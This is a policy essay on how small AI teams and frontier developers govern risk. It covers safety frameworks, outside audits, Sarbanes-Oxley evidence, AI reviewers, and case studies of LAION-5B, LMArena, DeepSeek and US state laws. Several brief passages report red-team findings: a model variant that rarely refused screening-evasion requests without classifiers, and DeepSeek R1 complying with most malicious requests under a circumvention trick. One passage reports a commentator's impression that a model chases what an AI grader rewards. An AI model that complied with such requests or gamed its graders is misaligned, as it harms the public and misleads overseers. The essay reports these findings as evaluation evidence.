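| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | No |
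| Set times for testing | 9 | Yes |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |

Some of these elements are easy for a small company, such as writing down a threshold and promising to stop there. Others take skilled labour, above all testing a model's full capabilities, which may require staff to retrain the model, connect it to tools and try many ways of prompting it. A fuller template from METR (2025) has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources for evaluation and independent outside evaluators. A small developer would have to hire qualified evaluators, bring them in from elsewhere or stay with less capable models.

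Staying behind the frontier can justify a light programme. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that lets developers whose models are well behind the best rely on inexpensive benchmark tests. A developer assumes its model will not cause a catastrophe if the model scores below a chosen level on general ability, scores well below experts and leading models on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. As soon as one of these conditions fails, the developer must take heavier measures, including intensive testing at least every six months, a yearly outside audit, and a written safety argument that a third party must approve before the developer trains a bigger model. None of these requirements depends on the number of employees. METR warns, though, that even these heavier measures may not be adequate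 for companies at the frontier.

The large developers do not follow the logic of expected harm very closely themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Most set thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still advised Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable. A small team that wrote down estimates for all five factors in the formula would, in that respect, be ahead of the best-funded companies in the field.

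### Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

Magic is probably the smallest of the twelve companies, although it stretches the meaning of "small team". TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, an entry in a vendor directory, lists it with 51 to 200 employees and $465 million in funding, which would pay for a risk department. Its policy is still the best available example of a light programme with a built-in point at which it must become heavier. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

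Magic's policy covers four dangers: hacking, automated AI research, models that can copy and sustain themselves, and potential help with biological weapons. Magic did not build full tests for these dangers at the outset. Once a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy. It must do so before substantial further development or any public release of such models. If the tests aren't ready, development halts until they are.

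The trigger was close to the frontier at the time. METR's template lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, at 48.8 percent on problems from April to June of that year. The programming score is easy to obtain, but it is only a proxy for danger, and its meaning shifts as the benchmark adds problems. Magic also reserved the right to raise the threshold, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts, if public evidence showed that models above it were safe.

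Little of this requires extra staff. Magic's engineers run the benchmark tests, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers", and must tell the leadership and the board at once if a model passes the threshold. One staff member reports to the board every quarter on the models' scores and the policy's progress. The arrangement is easy to keep up, but the people who build the models also decide whether the expensive duties begin.

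The policy is weaker on what happens next. Magic promised stronger protection for its model weights "if and when" it saw evidence of dangerous proficiency, whereas METR's template calls for that protection before a model reaches that point. Magic also didn't commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities, so its tests could understate the danger. Stelling and colleagues gave the policy 11 percent overall, against a median of 18 percent and a top score of 34 percent for Anthropic. They checked whether policies contained certain commitments, not how good those commitments were or how the companies behaved, so the score doesn't show how safely Magic works. Nor does it show that small companies write worse policies, since Naver, a much larger South Korean internet company, scored 10 percent.

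Magic has since become much more capable. In September, it reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. A run costing about $4 million then outperformed every open base model at predicting unseen text. Magic says it wants to build the best model for coding and autonomous AI research, and automated AI research is one of the four dangers in its own policy.

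Those comparisons measure text prediction, so they do not show whether a Magic model has passed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench or whether the company has written the tests it promised. Under the policy, the quarterly reports go to the board, and outsiders would learn that the light phase had ended only if Magic published the answer. Magic's progress does support basing the policy's threshold on ability, because a company that can match a leading open model for half a million dollars could reach that threshold without ever reaching one based on staff or spending.

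### The cost to useful small producers

If governance must match consequences, some small producers may decide to close, and their users would lose something valuable. Shavell recognised a version of this problem in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), which examines rules that let firms into a risky activity only if they have enough money or insurance to cover the harm they might cause. Such rules can improve firms' decisions, but they can also keep out firms with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

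In this example, the ratings are worth having only if the team governs them well. At €1,000 a case, 8,000 cases cost the clients €8 million a year, or €4,000 each. If the ratings save the average client €3,000 a year, clients would be better off without them. With the three changes in the table, the loss falls to about €58 per client, and the ratings are well worth having even if clients pay for the changes.

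The objection is more serious for teams that give their work away, because they have no fees to raise. If the maintainers of a free dataset faced duties they couldn't pay for, they might stop maintaining it, and people would keep using old copies that nobody corrected. If a ratings team closed, its clients might all move to one large competitor. If that competitor was no more accurate, the expected number of cases would stay the same, but more clients would make the same mistake at once and fewer would have a second rating to compare.

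These costs are a stronger objection to fixed lists of duties than to the general principle. Requiring every producer with 2,000 users to have a risk committee would drive out small teams for little benefit. If the rule instead required producers to lower expected harm by any means they chose, they could use staged release or better warnings. Even the flexible rule can still be expensive near the frontier. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that outside scrutiny should increase with risk and that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft can afford to prepare for those tests more easily than a start-up can.

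### Reach that nobody foresaw

A team can't match its safeguards to a reach it doesn't know about. The ratings team can count its subscribers, but a subscriber may pass a rating on to its bank or customers. People who release software may know how many times it has been downloaded but not which products contain it.

A small organisation could decide in advance which safeguards to add as its reach grows. The ratings team, for example, could decide to have a second colleague check each rating once it has 100 clients, and to begin staged release at 1,000. METR's template similarly has developers forecast when their models will reach the thresholds, so that the heavier measures do not come as a surprise. For anything the team can't withdraw, such as a published dataset, it is prudent to plan for the widest plausible use from the start.

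Teams can also change their own thresholds. xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. A small team that crossed 1,000 clients in a busy month would face the same temptation, probably with fewer people watching. Writing the threshold into a client contract would make it harder to abandon.

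### What recipients should do for themselves

Buyers make their own decisions, and a company that cancels a vital contract because of one rating, without calling the supplier, bears some of the blame. Shavell's 1986 model leaves this out because he assumed that victims could do nothing to prevent an accident. Putting the whole burden on the producer makes less sense when clients can easily check an output.

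It still makes sense for the team producing the ratings to do the work that every client would otherwise repeat. If checking whether a supplier's accounts are up to date takes an hour, doing it once saves 2,000 clients from spending an hour each. Clients are better placed to assess what only they know, such as how badly a supplier's failure would hurt them. But when responsibility is shared, the team may check less carefully because clients are supposed to verify important ratings, and clients may skip that verification because they are paying the team to have done it. To avoid this, the team has to say plainly which checks it has made and which it has left to clients.

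A supplier may have the best evidence that its rating is wrong, but it can't take part in this division of labour unless the team lets it. If the team showed each supplier its rating before publication and allowed a few days for objections, the team would gain a check that its clients can't provide.

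## The case that small teams need checks from outside

A supplier that reads its rating before publication provides an *outside check*, meaning a test or review by someone who neither produced the work nor answers to those who did. This check is one-sided, because suppliers will dispute ratings that are too harsh but not ones that are too kind. Supporters of outside checks think a small team that affects many people needs several of them. They accept that eight people can run good controls, but argue that a small team can't review its own work independently, lacks some specialist knowledge, and may have nobody to cover for an absent colleague. They therefore consider its programme adequate only if others fill these gaps.

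Absence is the most ordinary of these problems. The ratings team publishes almost 200 ratings a week. If the only final reviewer takes three weeks' leave, the team must hold back nearly 600 ratings, release them unchecked, or give them to a colleague who has never done the job.

Even a very large developer can lack specialist depth. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers that check for dangerous biology and on the model's own refusals. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on SecureBio's test of whether it would help users evade screening. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after it got access, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request on the test. Variants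 with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was limited to the model's own refusals.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long held that no one person should control a transaction from start to finish, a principle called *separation of duties*. One employee orders the goods, another approves the payment, and a third compares the bank statement with the ledger. An honest mistake then has to go unnoticed by three people, and a thief needs accomplices.

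For AI outputs, the main duties are building the system, approving what it releases and monitoring what happens afterwards. Suppose one member of the ratings team does all three and wrongly believes that one source of company accounts is always up to date. She will build that belief into the AI's instructions, see nothing odd in the resulting ratings, and assume that clients who complain have misunderstood. She also has a motive not to look closely for errors, because every rating she withdraws exposes her own mistake.

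Rules don't help much if the person they restrain can set them aside. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on what contributes to fraud. A lack of internal controls came first, at 32 percent, followed by people overriding existing controls, at 19 percent.

Eight people can and should separate these duties among themselves, since this takes little extra work. How much it helps depends on whether the second person makes different mistakes from the first. In the running example, the first review misses four serious errors a year. A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would cut that to 0.8 a year, or from 8,000 client cases to 1,600. But if three of the four errors got through because everyone in the team trusts the same outdated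 source, the second reviewer will miss those three and have an 80 percent chance of catching the fourth. That leaves 3.2 errors a year on average, or 6,400 cases.

Colleagues who use the same sources and learned the job from each other are probably closer to the second situation. They also share an employer, so a reviewer who wants to hold back a rating that the founder has promised to a client by that evening may be putting their job at risk.

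### Who can see what

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps, but each of them sees only part of the ratings team's work.

| Outsider | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model behaves in its own tests and across many customers | Whether a particular rating is right |
| Contracted reviewer | The ratings, sources and logs that the team opens up | What the team withholds, or changes after the visit |
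| Shared ethics board | How several small teams handle the same problem | Most of the day-to-day work |
| Insurer | Claims from many customers, and controls it can verify | How carefully someone reads a rating, and harm that never leads to a claim |
| Client organisations | Whether a supplier they used delivered | How the team reached its rating |

The provider knows the model best but knows almost nothing about suppliers. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The ratings team therefore can't treat the provider's safety testing as a test of the team's own ratings.

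Hiring a reviewer is the most direct kind of outside help, because the reviewer can look at the ratings themselves. Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) suggest that small firms commission "pay-per-use" audits in a standard format, as part of *SCOR*, a governance framework for networks of organisations that work with AI. A standard format would let a client compare two teams' audits, and would make it harder for a team to limit the reviewer to the parts it thinks are good.

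Their other proposal for small firms is a shared ethics board. Firms in one region or industry would pool money for a single body of experts, which would issue guidelines, check whether members follow them, and organise meetings with the people affected by members' systems. Members could start with two or three high-risk areas, such as privacy and bias, and add others as they grew. Twelve small ratings publishers paying €10,000 a year each could hire an expert none could afford alone, and that expert might notice the same fault at three of them.

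Such a board would be better at judging the team's rules than its ratings. If it met every quarter, the team would publish 2,500 ratings between meetings. Members might also be rivals who don't want to show each other their methods. Torkestani and Mansouri worry that large vendors could dominate the framework's joint meetings, and they recommend neutral facilitators and openly chosen participants. They have no pilot data, and they leave open whether ethics boards keep their authority after several rounds of new products.

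An insurer has money at stake, so it has a reason to ask hard questions. But it learns mainly from claims, and a supplier that lost customers because of a rating it never saw won't file a claim.

Clients have the evidence that the others lack, because they find out whether a supplier delivered. If the team asked all 2,000 of them to report failures, it could compare its ratings with what happened. But the comparison would miss unfairly bad ratings that led clients to drop a sound supplier, because that supplier would never get the chance to prove the rating wrong.

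### Small companies that the law excused from an outside check

No one has run an experiment in which some small AI teams get outside checks and others don't, so the closest substitute comes from US accounting law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and report on the managers' assessment.

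Since 2004, section 404(b) has required companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares to have an outside auditor assess whether their controls work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, kept postponing the requirement for smaller companies until Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. The exempt companies still assess their own controls, and an auditor still examines their accounts. Most are far bigger than a team of eight, but the exemption raises the same question of whether others can rely on what a small organisation says about itself.

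Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what the exemption saved and cost between 2007 and 2014. They compared audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies and estimated savings of $388 million. According to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*, a summary for lawyers, they also estimated that about 9.3 percent of the exempt companies that reported effective controls actually had ineffective ones. They had to infer this figure because no auditor had given an opinion on those controls.

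Ge and colleagues found two costs of this misreporting. Companies that left their faulty controls unrepaired had lower operating performance, worth $719 million in total. Their failure to disclose the faults also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. When bad news comes late, people who buy the shares in the meantime lose, but the people who sell to them gain, so the two figures should not be added together as total damage. The lower operating performance is a loss in itself, and it was nearly twice the savings.

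The shareholders of every exempt company shared the savings, but only the shareholders of the misreporting companies bore the costs. If the 9.3 percent estimate is right, more than nine in ten of the companies that vouched for their own controls were correct, but investors could not tell which ones. A client choosing between several small ratings publishers that all say their controls work cannot tell which ones are correct either.

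Other evidence favours self-assessment. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares companies worth less than $150 million, some of which were exempt from having an auditor test their controls. Once managers at the exempt companies had to report on their own controls, the likelihood of material misstatements fell significantly more there than at the others. Compulsory self-assessment evidently does some good by itself. But the non-exempt companies had been under the full rules since 2004 and may have had less left to improve, so the exempt companies may not have ended up with fewer errors.

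The evidence on later errors is also mixed. GAO reports an SEC analysis of restatements, which are material corrections to a company's accounts, from 2014 to 2016. In an average year, 2.5 percent of the small exempt companies issued one, compared with 2.7 percent of the medium-sized companies whose auditors tested their controls. The rate was 4.0 percent among "emerging growth companies", mostly young firms that a 2012 law exempts for up to five years, although their youth may explain some of that. In 2023, exempt companies made up about half of all companies that file accounts but issued 62 percent of all restatements.

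Restatements are an awkward measure here because they include only errors that someone found. If nobody outside tests a company's controls, it may restate less often because its errors stay hidden.

The auditors' record is also imperfect. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. That is a poor rate of warning, though the study could not include companies that avoided a correction by fixing a fault their auditor had found.

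Policymakers still treat the question as open. In May 2026, the SEC proposed extending the exemption to another 26.7 percent of registered companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Managers of those companies would still have to assess their own controls, as Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains.

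The accounting evidence supports outside checks for small AI teams, though the benefit could be larger or smaller than in accounting. The exempt companies lost one outside check but kept another, the annual audit of their accounts. A ratings team might have no outside check at all, so it could gain more from its first. But financial auditors follow a detailed standard for testing controls, while someone reviewing AI-written supplier ratings would have to work out much of the method alone and might catch less.

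### Whether AI can be the second reviewer

An AI reviewer is cheap and always available, which makes it appealing to a team that can't afford a human one. How well it works depends heavily on whether it has something reliable to check the work against.

Legal citations are a good test because a cited case either exists or doesn't. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted five kinds of error in 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, caught 82.8 percent of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, almost 20 percentage points more than without search.

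| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The brief misstates what the case decided | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free legal databases often leave out the official ones, so a better model with the same databases would have had the same problem. GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had left in the original briefs. The percentages don't show how often it raised false alarms, which matters to a small team because people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

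The ratings team could use AI in the same way. A model with access to the official company register could confirm that the supplier exists, that the team used its latest accounts, and that the figures in the rating match them. These checks would show if the team had confused two companies with similar names or used outdated accounts, two of the faults already described, but would miss any error in the register itself.

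Other questions, such as whether a supplier with falling cash reserves and a half-built factory is a good risk, can't be settled by checking a register and require judgement. AI models have so far done poorly at judging a comparably open question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

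Guessing between the two proposals would be right half the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, and other human researchers an estimated 77 percent. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swapped places. They also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions warned them against this.

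The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A reader of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers did have little time, with 90 minutes for their first scores on fifteen proposals, or six minutes each.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on the 92 pairs in this test. With that many pairs, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about five percentage points, so a score a little under 50 percent is hard to distinguish from one a little over it. Neither score would justify letting the model approve a rating.

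The people in the study were not reliable judges at first either. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. After they talked in pairs, their strong preferences matched 68 percent of the time. Some early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. A ratings team that hires an outsider for its hardest cases should therefore have that person discuss those cases with a colleague, since a score from someone who read the file alone may be of little use.

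Using AI both to write and to approve the ratings carries a further risk. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may differ from what the user wants. This is one user's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, an AI reviewer's approval would be least informative when a capable model had written the rating to win that approval.

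AI cannot fully replace an absent colleague either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. While the ratings team's reviewer is on leave, an AI model could still do the register checks, and the team could hold back the ratings that need judgement.

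### Cost, payment and shared blind spots

The accounting evidence gives critics their best argument about cost. When companies in GAO's sample lost their exemption, their audit fees rose that year by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller firms paid proportionately more for the test of their controls, even after regulators had revised the auditing standard, but did not show that the costs exceeded the benefits. Still, a team of eight could not pay anything like $219,000, and could not count on being rewarded for volunteering to be checked. When GAO asked credit-rating agencies about exempt companies that chose to have the auditor's test, two representatives said the test would raise their confidence in the accounts, while another said it might not affect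 the company's rating.

Supporters of outside checks can reply that the team needs something much smaller. Twenty days of a reviewer's time at €1,000 a day would cost each of the 2,000 clients €10 a year. Only four of the 10,000 published ratings contain serious errors, so a reviewer who read 200 at random each year would find one about every twelve years. The reviewer would learn more by slipping 50 deliberately faulty ratings into the team's review queue, much as Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs, and counting how many the team stops. The remaining days could go to the few ratings that could do the most harm.

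This still leaves out teams that have no clients to charge because they give their work away. Torkestani and Mansouri suggest public grants, which would make a small team's safety depend on a government budget.

Another objection is that a reviewer hired by the team wants to be hired again. The 66 percent of favourable opinions could reflect that pressure, although auditors may just have missed the faults. The same worry applies to certificates, and critics have disputed those of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. In US accounting, a separate nonprofit body inspects the auditors of public companies and can discipline them. A small AI team can't create such a body, but it can weaken the reviewer's incentive to please it. The team's clients could choose the reviewer, or a shared fund could pay for the work. The contract could also let the reviewer publish the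 findings without the team's approval.

Outside checks are least convincing when the outsider depends on the same technology as the team. Suppose fifty small publishers use one provider's model, and it misreads accounts in a certain format. All fifty will make the mistake, and a contracted reviewer who uses the same model to read the files may miss it too. A shared board could make this worse by recommending one tool to all its members. But if the provider finds the fault, it can correct it for everyone at once.

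Switching the reviewer to another company's model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. It would not have helped much on TASTE, where nearly all the models, drawn from eight companies, scored close to chance. The ratings team would do better to find evidence that no model produced. For example, it could look up which of the suppliers it rated a year ago have since become insolvent, and ask an outsider to compare that list with the ratings.

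## Whether an organisation's size indicates its impact, and where laws draw the line

Legislators who want to tighten or loosen checks on small AI teams must first decide which organisations a rule covers. Most laws use a figure that someone can look up, such as the number of employees, annual revenue or the computing power behind a model. Exempting small organisations makes sense if they rarely do much harm.

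Most small organisations don't affect many others. Suppose a country has 10,000 small firms that build AI products, and ten of them each have thousands of dependants. If every firm spent €216,000 on compliance, the European Commission's lower estimate for a start-up's first year, applying heavy rules to all of them would cost more than €2 billion. Firms that few outsiders rely on would bear nearly all of that cost. An exemption is therefore reasonable for most small firms, but harder to justify for the ten with thousands of dependants. Three real organisations show how many others a small group's work can affect.

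### LAION-5B

LAION is a German nonprofit, run largely by volunteers, that publishes data for training AI. In March 2022 it released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with the text that accompanied the image. The paper describing it has sixteen authors. The developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first powerful image generators that anyone could download, trained it on parts of the list. A fault in LAION-5B could therefore affect a product with millions of users.

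In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION's dataset that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside checks confirmed 1,008. Thiel had started with the entries that LAION's classifier scored as most likely to be unsafe, then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images. LAION withdrew the dataset the same month and published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel's work.

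More volunteers would probably not have found the problem. Only about one in 1.8 million entries was suspected, so a person who opened 10,000 links at random would have had roughly a half-percent chance of finding one. Finding them required fingerprint databases that child-protection bodies and a few technology companies control, so LAION needed help from an outsider with access more than it needed extra staff.

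The withdrawal came 21 months after the release. Anyone who had already downloaded the list could keep it, and models trained on it stayed in circulation. LAION had few staff and no significant sales, and a list of links takes no training compute, so none of the usual measures of size would have drawn a regulator's attention. A measure of reach would have done so once Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. But LAION kept no register of users, so a regulator would have had to trace popular models back to their training data.

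### LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53 percent.

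The ranking began in 2023 as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. Latka, a company-data site, estimates that it had about 41 employees in 2026 and puts its revenue at $30 million. Despite its small staff, the site had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The Next Web (2026) describes the leaderboard as the de facto scorecard for frontier models. Many people who rely on it, such as investors and software buyers, do not need to visit the site because they read the rankings in the news.

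*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies. It combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If the 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That can matter near the top of the table. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study of Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reproduces a December 2025 ranking in which only 21 points separated the highest-scoring open model from the seventh-highest.

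LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of this effect. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model and that private testing helps developers find versions that really are better. Both points are fair, but 11 points separated the second-highest-scoring open model from the fifth in the December table. A launch also gets most of its publicity before the new votes come in.

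Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open models' share of the leaderboard and said the true share was 40.9 percent. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately from models whose developers publish only the weights. They put the two groups' shares of the data at 8.9 and 29.7 percent, a total of 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

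Singh and colleagues also criticised how LMArena ran the site. They found that it had removed 205 of its 243 public models without notice, while listing 47 as retired. They also found that models from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, ten times the maximum for a nonprofit such as Allen AI. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve the user experience, and that any provider could test privately if there was capacity. It promised to say so explicitly, to mark retired models, and to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Its plans did not include the main recommendation, which was to publish every score and never let a company withdraw one.

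Each side had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the thirteen people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. According to Sacra, LMArena's revenue grows as its customers do more testing, and those customers include companies it ranks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have built up gradually, through one concession after another to large providers. A team of about forty people is badly placed to refuse such concessions to much larger companies whose models it needs.

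Thresholds based on headcount or revenue would have missed LMArena, and a threshold based on training compute could not apply because ranking models doesn't require training them. Its reach was obvious, but counting visitors would have left out most of the people who rely on the rankings.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou, China, that reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues describe it as one of the smaller developers, with less computing power than companies such as Alibaba. R1 nevertheless shocked investors, causing the chip-maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of market value in US history. By September 2025, 63 percent of all new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were built on Chinese models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had driven much of the growth.

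Soon after the release, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it quickly once Wiz reported it. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported that an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, but the gap is large. DeepSeek also could not change the copies of R1 that other people had already downloaded, and its licence let them modify and redistribute the model freely.

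R1's computing power would not have flagged it either. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters that a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

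The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took much less computing power than training V3 did. The total for both was about a third of the level at which EU law presumes serious risk, and about a thirtieth of California's threshold.

| | Employees | Training compute | Revenue | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | No | No | No | Yes, once Stable Diffusion used it |
| LMArena | No | No | No | Yes |
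| DeepSeek R1 | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

DeepSeek's revenue is unclear because some laws also count the income of other companies under the same control, and DeepSeek's founder also runs a hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek's own income was modest. In early 2025 it published a theoretical income of $562,027 for one day, or about $205 million a year, but said it actually earned much less.

The three cases show that an organisation can be small by every ordinary measure and still affect a great many people. They can't show how common such organisations are, because they were chosen for being famous. They also show a weakness in using reach as a measure, since in each case it became clear only after the work had spread. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that nobody has a full count of who uses an open model, because people can run it on their own machines.

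A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year. If a developer cut compute roughly fiftyfold, as Magic reported doing, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 2 × 10^24, and a threshold set at the old level would no longer cover it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states with laws on frontier models use compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide how much they must do. California's law came first. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above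 $500 million in the previous calendar year, and neither definition depends on the number of employees.

| Under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
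| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for staff | No | Yes |
| Face state fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

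A small frontier developer has to report an incident, but it faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't, because the attorney general can seek those penalties only from a large developer (see the row on fines). An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a developer of any size.

The facts that small developers must publish are also very basic. They include the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. None of this would help an outsider judge whether the model is dangerous. The duty begins only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a small company that kept a powerful model for its own use would not have to publish anything. A large developer in that position would still have to tell the state what it had found about the risks.

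Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. If it trained a model above the threshold, its lack of revenue would keep it in the lighter tier, whatever the model could do. Because the tier depends on the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties can also be delayed for a company that grows quickly. A start-up that earned $50 million in one year and $2 billion in the next would not become "large" until the year after that.

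Legislators expanded the lighter tier while amending the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, explains that an earlier version set the revenue line at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' objections, legislators raised the line to $500 million and dropped the audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

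New York also moved towards a revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written while New York's bill awaited the governor's decision, notes that the RAISE Act would have defined a large developer as one that spent at least $100 million on compute. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the compute test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spent $150 million of its investors' money on training compute but had little revenue would have been a large developer under the first version, but is not under the amended one.

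Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same two tiers but adds an outside check that the other states lack.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
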